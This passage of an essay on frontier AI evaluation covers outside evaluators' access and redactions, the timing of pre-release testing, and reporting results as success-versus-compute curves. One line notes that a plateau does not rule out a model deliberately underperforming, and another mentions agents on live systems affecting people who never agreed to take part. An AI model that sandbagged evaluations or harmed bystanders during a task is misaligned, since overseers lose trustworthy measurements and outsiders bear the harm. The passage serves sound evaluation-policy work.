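### Outside evaluators

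Kapoor and colleagues ask developers to let outsiders test models before release. They also want legal safe harbours to protect evaluators whose probing might break a company's terms of service. Outside testing most directly addresses the worry that developers choose their own conclusions, and it weakens their incentive not to look.

Developers have started to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic specifies that evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,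 Sam Altman, pledged in September.

The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewers' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal report, under an agreement that predated the new arrangements. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if a company does veto a review, readers may never learn that it existed.

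The later agreement gave METR much deeper access, but redactions in its November assessment still kept most of the key evidence from readers. With outside evaluation, readers therefore have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, which is an improvement if the evaluator is competent and independent. The public still can't check the results, which depend on the evaluator's skill and budget.

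Testing before release can also come too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for months. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which companies shared their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This schedule suits thresholds for automated research, which a model could cross without being released.

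### Results as a curve over compute

AISI proposes reporting a model's results as a curve of success against compute. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound. OpenAI's playbook recommends the same interpretation. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether the difficulty of the hardest tasks a model can solve levels off as its budget grows.

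Reporting scores at several token budgets addresses the objection that results depend on how much the tester can spend, because readers can see how much the budget mattered. It also gives stronger evidence for ruling a capability out, since a model that has stopped improving is more likely to have reached a limit than one that ran out of tokens. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget.

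On dangerous tasks, evaluators may be unable to reach the plateau. OpenAI notes that when AISI raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher budget. AISI estimates that work that would take a person a week needs billions of tokens. It is developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but a forecast would be weaker evidence than a completed test.

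A plateau also applies only to the scaffold that produced it. On OpenAI's own simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better when the scaffold condensed earlier work to keep the important parts in context. A tester whose scaffold lacks that feature might see the curve flatten and mistake a fault in the scaffold for a limit of the model. A flat curve also does not rule out deliberate underperformance by the model.

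The proposal suits structured tasks better than open-ended runs, because testers can plot a curve only if they can score the result at each budget. Ten repeats of the compiler project would cost about $200,000, and someone would still have to judge how good each compiler was at every stage. On live systems, larger budgets also mean longer runs, which give an agent more time to affect people who never agreed to take part.
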